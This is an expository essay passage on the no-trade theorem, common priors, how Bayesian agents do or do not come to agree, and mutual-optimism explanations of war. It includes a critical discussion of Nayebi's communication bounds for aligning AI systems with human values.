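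Without a common prior, agents may bet simply because their priors differ. If Alice's prior is 0.7, Bob's is 0.5, and neither has private information, neither learns anything from the other's acceptance, and the bet goes ahead. But different priors do not always lead to bets. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, found that if agents could already bet on an event before new information arrived, their different priors about it give them no reason to trade afterwards. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* shows that when both sides also have private information that varies smoothly, there is a middle range of odds at which neither will bet either way. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, measures how far agents' beliefs are from having a common prior on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distance is 0.05, it cannot be common knowledge that everyone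 expects to gain 5% of the largest payment in the bet.

Without common knowledge of willingness to bet, both sides can accept, as the naive bettors do in situation 3. However, *Learning and Belief Based Trade* explains that equilibrium can also rule out betting. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Anyone can refuse every bet and get zero, so no player's average gain can be below zero. Since the gains sum to zero, every player's average gain is zero, and a player who strictly dislikes risk would rather not bet.

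When a bet has zero expected gain, an agent's attitude to risk determines whether they take it. In situation 3, a risk-neutral Alice is indifferent and might bet. People who enjoy risk will bet on a coin toss even without private information.

The last premise is that information is the only source of gain from trade. Suppose a storm has a 0.1 chance of destroying Alice's harvest, which is worth 100. She pays Bob 12, and he promises her 100 if the storm comes. He gains 2 on average and she no longer bears the risk, so both may be better off even though they agree on the storm's probability. Milgrom and Stokey note that if the market lacks a contract for some risk, people may want to bet on related news as an imperfect substitute.

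All of these arguments also assume that agents draw correct conclusions from what they see. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, written in 1989, worked out which errors lead to betting. One of his examples fits a commander, Alice, who remembers only good news. She gets a report from each flank, and her side wins if both are good. Both are good with probability 3/7, only the left with probability 2/7, and only the right with probability 2/7. When only one report is good, she remembers it, forgets the other and puts her chances of winning at 3/5. A Bayesian would infer from remembering only one report that the other was bad. Alice always accepts an even bet that her side will win. Bob, who hears no reports and puts her chances at 3/7, always takes the other side. Their willingness to bet is common knowledge, and she loses a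 seventh of the stake on average, despite always knowing more than he does.

Someone who forgets bad news is not always easy to exploit. Geanakoplos showed that agents with a common prior will not bet in equilibrium if they never rule out the truth, always know what they know, and remember reports in a fixed order, so that anyone who remembers one also remembers every earlier one. Alice breaks the last condition, which takes at least two reports, because she sometimes remembers only the left one and sometimes only the right.

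### Why people speculate anyway

Speculation is common in real markets, and economists have explained it by dropping one or another of the no-trade theorem's premises. A common explanation is noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Wikipedia's *No-trade theorem* lists their absence among the theorem's conditions.

Suppose a contract pays 100 if a fortress wall holds, and Bob has a report that puts the chance at 0.6. A stranger offers him the contract for 50. The stranger may be an insider who knows the wall will fail, or may just need cash. If the chance of an insider is s, the contract is worth 60(1 − s) to Bob, so he buys if s is below 1/6. Noise traders, who trade for reasons such as needing cash, therefore give informed people someone to profit from. This also answers Milgrom and Stokey's question about why anyone would pay for information. Gains still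 sum to zero, so the informed traders' profits are the noise traders' losses.

Insurance is similar, since a trader who wants protection will accept a price that is unfavourable on average. *A Model of Rational Speculative Trade* gives a less familiar explanation, in which traders learn how skilled they are by trading. The no-trade theorem would apply if they traded only once, but newcomers who expect to trade again have a reason to accept a loss at first, because they may find they are skilled enough to profit later.

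Noise and insurance explain trade in anonymous markets much better than they explain a bet between two people who know each other's circumstances. If Alice and Bob publicly bet on the skirmish, and neither needs insurance or enjoys risk, the likely explanations are different priors or faulty reasoning. A war that both sides expect to win resembles such a bet, except that fighting also destroys part of the stake.

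### The theorem in reverse

With finitely many states, agents lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet that every agent expects to gain from in every state, so that it is common knowledge that they all expect to gain. The absence of any such bet therefore shows that the agents have a common prior.

Several researchers proved this result in the 1990s. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, recalls proving it in his 1991 thesis and publishing it in 1994 as part of a lemma in an appendix, having "(foolishly)" not attached much importance to it. Nau and McCardle had already proved it implicitly in 1990. Feinberg found it independently in his 1996 thesis, the basis of *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (Feinberg, 2000). *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) proves it in less than two pages.

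Samet asks which priors could have produced an agent's present beliefs. Alice has one set of beliefs for each of her cells. These don't determine how likely she once thought each cell was, so any weighted average of them could be her prior. The averages form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Bob's possible priors form another convex set, and a common prior is a point in both. If the sets do not meet, a flat surface separates them. This surface defines a list of payments from Bob to Alice, one for each state, whose average is positive under every prior Alice could have and negative under every prior Bob could have, so both expect to win the bet.

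In the reserves example without the storm, Alice's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4} and Bob's are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Conditioning does not change the ratio between two states in the same cell, so ratios in the prior can be read from current beliefs. Alice thinks state 1 is 2 times as likely as state 2. Bob thinks state 2 is 1/3 as likely as state 4. Alice thinks state 4 is 3/2 times as likely as state 3, and Bob thinks state 3 is as likely as state 1. Multiplying these ratios gives 2 × 1/3 × 3/2 × 1 = 1, as it must if they share a prior. Rodrigues-Neto calls this a cycle equation and proves that beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when every such equation holds.

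Now suppose that when Bob has no reserves, he thinks Alice is three times as likely to have them as not. The last ratio and the product both become 1/3. No common prior fits these beliefs, so there must be a bet that both always like, such as this one.

| State | Who has reserves | Payment from Bob to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice only | −2 |
| 2 | both | 5 |
| 3 | neither | 4 |
| 4 | Bob only | −2 |

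Alice expects to gain 0.33 if she has reserves and 0.4 if she has none. Bob expects to gain 0.25 if he has reserves and 0.5 if he has none.

The change in Bob's beliefs does not affect his estimate that Alice's side would win, because her side wins in both state 1 and state 3. Someone who looked only at the estimates of who would win could not detect that the agents no longer shared a prior. A test for a common prior has to include what the agents believe about each other's information. Morris (2020) likewise proves that if agents can bet only on the event, and not on what others know, the absence of bets establishes something weaker than a common prior.

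With the storm included, Alice and Bob have a common prior under Samet's definition, because they have the same beliefs in a storm. That prior gives calm weather a probability of zero. Morris's version of the theorem requires the prior to give every cell a positive probability, and accordingly counts a bet even if some agents only break even in some cells.

### Testing for a common prior

None of this requires the agents to have ever held the common prior. Hellman and Pintér point out in *Charges and Bets* that two agents may have started from different priors and still count as having a common one, if a single prior would account for their current beliefs. The economist Faruk Gul objected to the assumption of a common prior by asking what it could mean to accept one that nobody ever held. One answer is that it means accepting that no bet could be commonly known to favour everyone. This does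 not settle whether agents ought to have a common prior.

In principle, then, one could test for a common prior by asking Alice and Bob what they believe today, but how much this would reveal depends on their partitions. In *How Common Are Common Priors?*, Hellman and Samet found that for some partitions every possible set of beliefs has a common prior, while for all others only a vanishingly small subset does. Rubinstein's email exchange has a partition of the first kind if the computers stop after a fixed number of messages. Its states form a chain in which only one agent compares each state with the next, so there is no loop and no equation that the beliefs must satisfy. The reserves example has a loop, and beliefs chosen at random would almost never satisfy its equation.

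With infinitely many states, agents may have no common prior even when there is no bet that everyone likes, as an example by Feinberg shows. Hellman and Pintér restored the equivalence between having a common prior and having no such bet by also admitting priors whose probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events, such as a prior over the whole numbers that gives each number probability zero.

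Collecting the answers is harder, because the test needs the beliefs Alice would have in cells she is not in. In practice, one can observe these only through what Bob thinks she might believe, what she thinks he thinks, and so on. Lipman (2003) showed that from any finite number of these levels, one can learn only whether the agents could agree on which states are possible. A questionnaire that stopped at the tenth level could therefore show that Alice and Bob had no common prior only if one of them had ruled out something that the other had not.

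## What happens when the agents start from different priors

If Alice and Bob have different priors, they can work out each other's evidence from the probabilities they announce and still end up disagreeing, sometimes by more than they did at first. Suppose Alice's prior probability that her side will win is 0.8, and Bob's prior probability that Alice's side will win is 0.2. Each then hears from a different scout, who predicts the result correctly three times out of four, whichever side will win. The scouts' errors are independent, and Alice and Bob know all of this, including each other's priors.

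The arithmetic is simpler in odds. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. A prediction of victory for Alice's side multiplies the odds by 3, and a prediction of defeat divides them by 3. Alice's scout predicts defeat and Bob's predicts victory.

| Stage | Alice's estimate | Bob's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scouts report | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After each hears their own scout | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
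| After Alice announces 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.2 | 0.371 |
| After Bob announces 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Alice's probability of 0.571 is odds of 4 to 3. Bob knows that she started at 4 to 1, so he infers that her scout predicted defeat and divides his own odds by 3. From his reply, Alice infers that his scout predicted victory. The two predictions cancel, so both agents return to their priors. Their estimates are now common knowledge but differ by 0.6, and neither agent has any private information left to share.

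With the same evidence, Alice's odds are always 16 times Bob's, because that is the ratio of their prior odds. She can therefore announce in advance that his probability will end up below hers, and she will always be right. Hanson proved that such forecasts are impossible between honest Bayesians with a common prior. Aaronson's limit on the number of messages also fails, because his proof averages both agents' estimates over one prior.

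### When the agents don't know each other's priors

Bob could interpret Alice's estimate of 0.571 only because he knew her prior. If he wrongly assumed that her prior was 0.2 like his own, no single scout could have moved her to 0.571. He might conclude that she had several scouts, whose predictions together multiplied her odds by 16/3. He would then raise his own estimate from 0.429 to 0.8 because he had mistaken a prediction of defeat for strong evidence of victory.

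If Bob is unsure of her prior, her announcement may tell him nothing. Suppose he thinks her prior was equally likely to be 0.8 or 4/13 (about 0.31), regardless of who would win. An announcement of 0.571 means that her scout predicted defeat if her prior was 0.8, and victory if it was 4/13. Bob gives this announcement a probability of one half whichever side would win, so his estimate doesn't change.

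Alice could avoid the problem by announcing how much her evidence changed her odds. If she says it divided them by 3, Bob can use that without knowing her prior, as long as they agree on how reliable scouts are. Agents who don't know each other's priors therefore do better to exchange evidence, or a measure of its strength, than estimates. But this only returns Alice and Bob to the case in the table, where they share all their evidence and remain 0.6 apart.

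### Must rational agents share a prior?

Economists often call the view that agents must share a prior the Harsanyi doctrine. As Hellman (2012) recounts in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, models of bargaining, auctions, securities trading and many other subjects assume it, although economists have never stopped arguing over its justification. Aumann defended it in 1987 partly on practical grounds, arguing that if all agents share a prior, a theorist can attribute every difference in their beliefs to differences in information and study the effects of information alone.

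Critics answer that the usual definition of a rational agent doesn't support the doctrine. The statistician Leonard Savage derived an agent's probabilities from the agent's choices, as economists derive tastes. His axioms allow two agents to have different probabilities, just as they allow different tastes. The betting test answers Gul's objection that nobody ever held a common prior, but it gives no reason why agents ought to have one. Stephen Morris surveyed the arguments in 1995 and concluded that rationality alone does not imply a common prior.

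The strongest argument for the doctrine concerns where different priors could come from. Aaronson argues that if Alice and Bob have different priors because they had different teachers, then their priors were the same before they met those teachers. The teachers were just evidence that each of them conditioned on. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended this reasoning back to the genes each person received at conception. Someone who learns that different genes would have given her the opposite opinion has reason to doubt her own. Aaronson asks how she could favour her own prior over someone else's when the two might have been switched at birth.

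In 2006 Hanson turned this into a theorem about agents who have beliefs about the origins of their priors. Suppose a coin toss gave Alice the prior of 0.8 and Bob the prior of 0.2, when it could have done the reverse. If Alice thinks the toss had nothing to do with who would win, she has no reason to prefer her number to Bob's. She can consistently keep it only if she thinks the toss was more likely to give her 0.8 when her side was going to win. For example, if she would have said 0.5 before the toss, she must think it gave her the higher number with probability 0.8 if her side would win and 0.2 if it would lose. Learning the result then moves her from 0.5 to 0.8, which is her prior. By the same reasoning, Bob must think the toss favoured her with probability 0.2 if her side would win and 0.8 if it would lose, so they must disagree about how the coin worked. Hanson concluded that Bayesians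 who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

An agent can escape this conclusion in two ways. She can reject the further standard of rationality that Hanson's argument needs, since conditioning requires her to revise a prior in the light of evidence but not because of where it came from. Alice and Bob may also disagree about where their priors came from. If they had different beliefs before the toss, going back to those beliefs won't make them agree. Hanson's result is still awkward for anyone who accepts that their prior was an accident, because they must explain why the accident happened to lead them towards the truth.

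Aaronson had hoped to explain disagreement without entering this "metaphysical abyss", by showing that agreement takes too much communication or computation. When he found that complexity was not a major barrier, he concluded that we have to ask again where different priors come from. If honest people who reason well still disagree, the assumption to give up is that they share a prior. His case is much stronger for communication than for computation, because his simulation of two Bayesians takes far too long to run.

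### When shared evidence makes up for different priors

Another defence of the common prior is that experience will produce one, because people who see enough of the same evidence should come to agree wherever they started. Suppose Alice and Bob now hear the same series of scouts, who are each right three times out of four and make mistakes independently.

| Predictions of victory minus predictions of defeat | Alice's estimate | Bob's estimate | Gap |
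|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.692 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.953 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.9997 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

Alice's odds are 16 times Bob's in every row, but this makes less difference to their probabilities as both approach certainty. If her side would win, predictions of victory should outnumber predictions of defeat by six after about twelve scouts. Savage held that a Bayesian who gives the truth a positive probability will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative.

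David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962, known as the merging of opinions. If two agents agree on which events have probability zero, their predictions of future observations converge. To see why, let r be the probability Alice gave in advance to everything observed so far, divided by the probability Bob gave to it. Each new observation multiplies r by the ratio of the probabilities they had just given to that observation. Under the theorem's condition, r converges to a positive limit with probability 1, so these ratios approach 1 and the two agents' predictions converge. With the scouts, r tends to 4 if Alice's side would win and to 1/4 if it would lose.

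The condition matters because conditioning cannot raise a probability that an agent has set to zero. If Bob is certain that Alice's side would lose, no number of scouts will change his mind.

### Evidence that nobody is sure how to read

The scouts bring Alice and Bob to agreement only because both know that scouts are usually right. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, studied what happens when agents are unsure how reliable their sources are. They point out that experts with access to the same data disagreed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and that people who believed it did presumably dismissed inspectors' contrary evidence as biased.

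Suppose all the predictions come from one spy, whose accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are right. Alice and Bob are both 90% sure that the spy's accuracy is above 0.5. They consider all accuracies above 0.5 equally likely, and all accuracies below 0.5 equally likely, so an accuracy of 0.7 is nine times as likely as one of 0.3. Their beliefs about the spy's accuracy don't depend on whether Alice's side would win or lose.

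After an endless series of predictions, 70% turn out to favour Alice's side. There are two explanations:

- her side would win, and the spy is right 70% of the time;
- her side would lose, and the spy is right only 30% of the time.

Both explanations fit the whole series equally well, so Alice and Bob can weigh them only by their prior beliefs. The first explanation requires an accuracy that they thought nine times as likely as the one the second requires, so the series multiplies their odds by 9, moving Alice to 0.973 and Bob to 0.692. Two agreeing predictions from scouts known to be right three times out of four would move them exactly as far as this infinite series from a spy of uncertain accuracy.

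The general rule is similar. Let f(x | win) be how likely an agent thinks an accuracy of x is if Alice's side would win, and f(x | lose) the same if it would lose. If a fraction ρ of the predictions favours her side, the endless series multiplies the agent's odds by

f(ρ | win) / f(1 − ρ | lose).

If accuracies below one half are impossible, one of the two terms is zero whenever ρ is not exactly one half, and the agent learns the truth. Alice and Bob don't have to know the spy's accuracy, or even agree about it, as long as both are certain that the spy is right more often than wrong. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is possible, the ratio is finite and never zero, so the agent's final estimate always depends on the prior. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that two agents with different priors will then be certain, before they see any evidence, that they will never agree.

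The result is compatible with the merging of opinions, since Alice and Bob agree that 70% of future predictions will favour her side. They still can't agree on whether her side will win. Alice ends up 97% sure that the spy is usually right, while Bob, who expected her side to lose, is only 69% sure.

The same evidence can also make agents disagree more. Suppose both start at 0.5, but Alice is 90% sure that the spy is usually right, and Bob is 90% sure that the spy is usually wrong. If 70% of the predictions favour her side, her probability rises to 0.9 and his falls to 0.1. If only 30% favour it, hers falls to 0.1 and his rises to 0.9. Either way, their disagreement grows from 0 to 0.8. Starting slightly above or below 0.5 would have nearly the same effect.

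Acemoglu and colleagues found that when the agents are almost certain how to read the evidence, whether the problem disappears depends on how quickly their probabilities fall for accuracies far from the one they expect. Suppose Alice expects the spy's accuracy to be very close to 0.8 and Bob expects it to be very close to 0.6. If her side would win, Alice expects about 80% of the predictions to favour it. That frequency would surprise Bob. Either her side would win and the accuracy is 0.8, which is 0.2 away from the 0.6 he expected, or it would lose and the accuracy is 0.2, which is 0.4 away.

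If Bob's beliefs about the accuracy follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smaller surprise is about 400 times as likely as the larger one. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is about 26 billion times as likely, so the more confident Bob was, the more surely he learns the truth. But if his probabilities fall only as the inverse square of the distance from 0.6, the smaller surprise is at most 4 times as likely, however narrow the peak. His odds then rise from 1:4 to about 1:1. Alice expects to become almost certain that her side would win while Bob stays near 0.5, even though each began almost certain of the spy's accuracy.

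Agents may have good reason to doubt a source in this way. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of someone who supplies evidence to manipulate the agents' beliefs. A spy who reports on an enemy army may well be working for the enemy. Shared experience can thus justify a common prior when everyone is certain which way the evidence points, but not in general.

### Nearly common priors

If priors differ only a little, the disagreement that can survive is also small. Many priors are compatible with an agent's present beliefs, so one can measure how far Alice and Bob are from a common prior by the smallest distance between a prior compatible with her beliefs and one compatible with his. The distance between two priors is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each state, which equals the largest difference between their probabilities for any event.

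In the reserves example, suppose again that on a calm day when Bob has no reserves, he thinks Alice is three times as likely to have them as not. Their beliefs then have no common prior.

| State | Who has reserves | Alice's closest prior | Bob's closest prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice only | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 2 | both | 0.214 | 0.107 |
| 3 | neither | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 4 | Bob only | 0.214 | 0.321 |

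The distance between Alice's and Bob's priors is 0.107, so the probabilities they give any event differ by at most that much. If it were common knowledge that Alice's estimate of some event was a and Bob's was b, the averaging in Aumann's proof would make a the event's probability under her prior and b its probability under his. So a and b could differ by at most 0.107. When the distance is zero, a and b must be equal, which is Aumann's theorem.

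Hellman showed that the distance cannot rise as the agents learn more. Each cell fixes the ratios between the prior probabilities of its states, and splitting a cell frees some of those ratios, so a finer partition is compatible with more priors. Hellman also found a limit on how many splits are needed before a common prior exists. For two agents and D states, the limit follows from a result he proved with Samet. If the two partitions link all the states and have D + 1 cells between them, every possible set of beliefs fits a common prior. The calm reserves example has four states and four cells. If Bob finds out whether Alice has reserves whenever he has none, his cell {1, 3} splits, the number of cells rises to five, and the remaining beliefs fit the original common prior.

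With more than D cells in total, a common prior in this sense always exists, even if the partitions no longer link all the states. But it may give probability zero to everything Alice and Bob consider possible, in which case its existence doesn't help them.

### Building a common prior by exchanging messages

Nayebi uses Hellman's limit to extend Aaronson's theorem to agents who start from different priors. He applies the result to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. In his model, a group of people and AI systems must reach similar estimates of several quantities between 0 and 1, such as how helpful or harmful a response is.

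| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | the number of quantities the agents must agree on |
| N | the number of agents |
| D | the number of states for each quantity |
| ε | the largest gap between two estimates that counts as agreement |
| δ | the permitted probability that some estimates are further apart |
| ν | the distance between two agents' priors, added up over the states without halving |

The agents reach ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement if, for each quantity, every two agents' estimates are within ε of each other, except with probability at most δ. In the general definition, each quantity has its own ε and δ. The definition leaves open which agent's prior to use to calculate the probability, which matters when the priors differ.

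For each quantity, Nayebi has the agents follow three steps.

1. They announce their estimates in turn, and everyone rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else.
2. After each round, they check whether their present beliefs fit a common prior, and return to step 1 if not.
3. Once a common prior exists, they all adopt it and continue with Aaronson's protocol.

For step 2, Nayebi (2025) gives a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear conditions. The program searches for D prior probabilities whose ratios match every agent's beliefs in every cell. This requires the agents to know far more about each other than their estimates reveal.

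The number of messages needed is at most of order

MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

The first term counts the messages needed to build the common prior. Passing news around a ring takes about N messages. Each of the N partitions can split at most D − 1 times, so there are at most about ND splits and N²D messages for each quantity. The second term counts the messages needed to agree afterwards. It is larger than necessary because Nayebi uses 1/(δ²ε²) where Aaronson's bound has 1/(δε²). Using Aaronson's figure would reduce the term to M²N⁵/(δε²).

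In the reserves example with Bob's odd belief, M is 1, N is 2 and D is 4, so the first term is 16, but one announcement is enough. If both sides have reserves, Alice announces 1 and Bob learns that she has them. His earlier belief that she was three times as likely to have them no longer matters. Their remaining beliefs fit a common prior, and he also announces 1.

The procedure fails in the example with the scouts. There are eight states, since Alice's side may win or lose and each scout may predict either result. After two announcements, Alice and Bob know both predictions, so they have four cells each. Each cell contains one state in which her side wins and one in which it loses. Alice's odds are 16 times Bob's in every cell, so no common prior fits. Splitting the cells once more would make a common prior possible, but someone would have to learn who will win, and neither of them knows.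 Further announcements rule out nothing, so the agents keep returning to step 1 forever.

Nayebi's proof misses such cases because it assumes that as long as two agents disagree, one of them will soon hear something that rules out a state. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that this is true with a common prior. Without one, agents can still disagree when neither has private information left. The simplest case has two states and no scouts, with Alice at 0.8 and Bob at 0.2. Hellman's limit is correct, but it counts the splits needed and doesn't guarantee that conversation will produce them. Nayebi's upper bound therefore holds only if the agents' combined private information is enough to remove the conflict between their priors.

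Even where the procedure works, the first term can be very large. If each side has 20 units that may or may not have ammunition, D is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, and the first term is over 4 trillion messages. Alice and Bob could instead tell each other the condition of every unit in 40 bits, and they would then know the exact state and not need a prior. The bound is so much larger because it assumes that cells split one at a time, while a single announcement can split millions.

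Agents with limited computing power need much more time. In Nayebi's model, as in Aaronson's, they estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, and the time they need to build the common prior grows exponentially with D. Since D grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe a state, Nayebi calls the time doubly exponential in that number.

### The least a common prior can cost

Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which say how many bits the agents must exchange in the worst case.

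| Kind of protocol | Bits needed, at least of order |
|---|---|
| Any protocol | MN² log(1/ε) |
| The agents' beliefs end up no further apart than their priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| The agents first build a common prior from the ratios between their beliefs, and no message changes the odds between two states by more than a fixed factor per bit | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The second bound is hardly stronger than the first, because Nayebi takes ν to be at most 1. The third bound applies to partitions that link all the states with as few connections as possible. By Hellman and Samet's theorem, beliefs on such partitions always fit some common prior, so ν has to be the distance between the priors the agents started from. The factor D appears because a prior over D states has about D separate numbers, any of which may need adjusting.

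Rubinstein's chain of emails, cut off after a fixed number of messages, has partitions of this kind. With 1,000 states, two agents, one quantity, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the third bound is about 4 × (100 + 6.6), or 430 bits, ignoring its constant factor. Alice and Bob could instead each name their cell in 9 bits. Their cells share exactly one state, so both would know the true state after 18 bits. The bound is larger because it includes the communication needed to reconcile the priors first, which these agents don't need to do.

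Nayebi concludes that aligning AI systems with all human values is intractable, and that people should choose a small set of objectives. The lower bound for all protocols supports this only when the number of objectives is huge. For five objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, it is about 3,300 bits, or less than half a kilobyte. In the same case, with δ = 0.1, the second term of the upper bound is about 10¹⁵ messages. Nayebi describes the two bounds as close for some kinds of protocol, up to polynomial terms, but in a case of this size those terms account for nearly all of the upper bound.

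## Rivals estimating who would win a conflict

Rivals who would rather draw lots than fight don't have to agree exactly on who would win. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to each side, and a fight would cost Alice's side c_A and Bob's side c_B, whoever won. If Alice puts her side's chance of winning at a, fighting is worth a − c_A to her, so she accepts a draw that she would win with probability q if q is at least a − c_A. If Bob puts Alice's chance at b, fighting is worth 1 − b − c_B to him, so he accepts the draw if q is at most b + c_B. Some value of q suits both whenever

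a − b ≤ c_A + c_B.

The total cost of fighting is the largest disagreement that still allows a peaceful settlement, and it can be used as ε in Aaronson's limit of 1/(δε²) messages.

| Cost of fighting to each side | Largest gap that leaves room for a draw (ε) | Messages, at most, for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 250 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 25,000 |

The sharper bound for events cuts these figures to a quarter. Under either bound, the smaller the losses from a war, the longer the rivals may have to talk to avoid it. Disagreement can rule out a draw only when the rivals are optimistic about their own chances. If each side rates its own chances lower than the other side does, a is below b, and some draw suits both sides however far apart a and b are.

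These limits hold for honest Bayesians with a common prior, and the gap between their estimates may still exceed ε a tenth of the time. Political scientists have argued for two decades about whether disagreement would ever lead such agents to fight.

### Can optimism on both sides cause a war?

Rivals are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought a crisis tends to become a war if the two nations disagree about which is stronger, and many scholars have adopted this explanation.

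Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) uses a version of the no-trade argument to deny that mutual optimism can explain war between rational leaders with a common prior. It begins with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own result, and may bet, for a small fee, that theirs is higher. The bet unravels as the envelope swap did, but starting from the low rolls. Players with a 3 or less won't bet, so a player with a 4 could at best tie and shouldn't bet either. The same reasoning then rules out betting with a 5, and finally with a 6, since two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing.

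Their theorem replaces the dice with military strength. War breaks out only if both sides stand firm. Either side can choose a settlement instead, on terms that may depend on the facts but not on how the two sides behaved. Suppose that in some equilibrium both stand firm in a set of states W. War is a public event, so W is common knowledge when war breaks out. Averaged over W, Alice's chance of winning must be at least her share of the settlement plus her cost of fighting, and the same goes for Bob. Their chances add up to 1 and so do their shares, so adding the two conditions would make 1 at least as large as 1 plus the two costs, which is impossible if fighting is costly. No such equilibrium exists.

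The theorem still holds under some faulty reasoning, such as when leaders ignore bad news, provided they never rule out the truth and any two sets of possibilities they could end up considering either don't overlap or lie one inside the other. The commander who remembered only good news breaks the second condition. The possibilities she considers when she remembers only the left report overlap those she considers when she remembers only the right one, but neither set contains the other.

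In 2011 Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected that this model lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In their example, each side would win half the time and fighting costs each 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives one side (Alice) 0.8 and the other (Bob) 0.2. Bob would rather fight, but if Alice chooses the settlement, he has to accept it. Neither has any private information, so the peace doesn't depend on what they infer from each other's behaviour. In a market, anyone can decline a trade and leave both parties as they were, but a side that declines to fight can still be attacked.

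The theorem also depends on its assumption about the terms of settlement. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”*, let Alice gain slightly more if she stands firm and Bob gives way. Suppose this extra gain is 0.05, war is worth 0.25 to her, and the settlement is worth 0.8 to her if Bob is willing to fight. She then stands firm whenever she thinks the chance that he would fight is below about 8%, and if he is willing, there is a war.

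Their own explanation is based on bargaining. Alice makes one offer, and Bob either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose Bob knows whether his side is strong, with a 0.7 probability of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 probability, and that fighting costs each side 0.1. A strong Bob accepts a share of 0.6 or more, and a weak Bob accepts 0.2 or more. If Alice thinks he is equally likely to be either, offering 0.6 leaves her 0.4 for certain. Offering 0.2 gives her 0.8 if he is weak and a war worth 0.2 if he is strong, which averages 0.5. She therefore makes the low offer, and war follows half the time. With these numbers, she takes the risk whenever she thinks the probability that Bob is strong is below 2/3. Economists call this the risk-return trade-off.

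Once Bob refuses, Alice knows that he is strong and would gladly raise her offer to 0.6. Fey and Ramsay had already raised this point and blamed such wars on the rules of the game, because with a hotline one of the leaders would call with an acceptable proposal. Slantchev and Tarar gave two answers. First, if Alice can always prolong the talks and is content with the status quo, she has no reason to concede anything, so Bob never gets better terms however strong he is. Second, Alice may still be too optimistic after one refusal. Suppose Bob would win with probability 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and Alice assigns these cases probabilities of 0.3, 0.33 and 0.37. Her best opening offer is 0.15, which only the weakest Bob accepts. After a refusal, she would still rather offer 0.4, which the strongest Bob rejects, than the 0.65 that would guarantee peace.

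Fey and Ramsay assume that a side that prefers the settlement can always prevent the war, while Slantchev and Tarar assume that it must first offer terms the other side likes at least as much as fighting. The second assumption is right for a lottery settlement, because either rival can reject the odds and attack. Fey and Ramsay's theorem therefore fits a duel, which both sides must agree to, better than an invasion, which one side can start alone.

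### War without mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that their earlier assumptions were a "thought experiment" for testing the logic of the explanation, and then studied games in which either side can start a war. They assume that the terms of peace do not depend on the rivals' behavior, and they call a side optimistic if its private information makes it prefer war to those terms. In every such game, if pure strategies lead to war when both sides are optimistic, they also lead to war in some state where at least one side is not, so mutual optimism is never necessary for war in these games.

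In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) extended the argument to bargaining. They point out that only one side is uncertain in Slantchev and Tarar's model, so at most one side can be optimistic. That side's optimism is also defined by the same threshold at which it makes the risky offer. War becomes less likely as Alice grows more hopeful. In the example above, it breaks out 60% of the time if she thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Bob is strong, and 1% of the time if she thinks the probability is 0.01. If Bob has even a little doubt about Alice's strength, war no longer coincides exactly with what Slantchev and Tarar call mutual optimism.

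In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, each side's strength is a random number between 0 and 1 that only that side knows. If Alice's is s and Bob's is t, her side wins with probability 1/2 + (s − t)/4, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Their private estimates differ by more than the total cost of 0.2 only if s + t exceeds 1.8, which happens in 2% of cases. In the equilibrium that Fey and Ramsay compute, wars occur over a much larger range of strengths, because a stronger Alice makes a tougher demand to show her strength, and Bob refuses tougher demands more often. At strengths of 0.95 and 0.075, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to slightly more than one, but there is no war. Optimism in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

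A gap between rivals' estimates that is smaller than the cost of fighting does not guarantee peace, as an example in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) shows. Each side has a hidden weakness with probability 1/3. A side without one wins 65% of its fights against a side with one, and all other fights are even. Fighting costs each side 0.1, and the alternative is an equal split, worth 0.5 to each. A side without a weakness puts its chance of winning at 0.55, so fighting is worth 0.45 to it. Fighting is worth only 0.3 to a side with a weakness, so both kinds of side expect to do better from the split.

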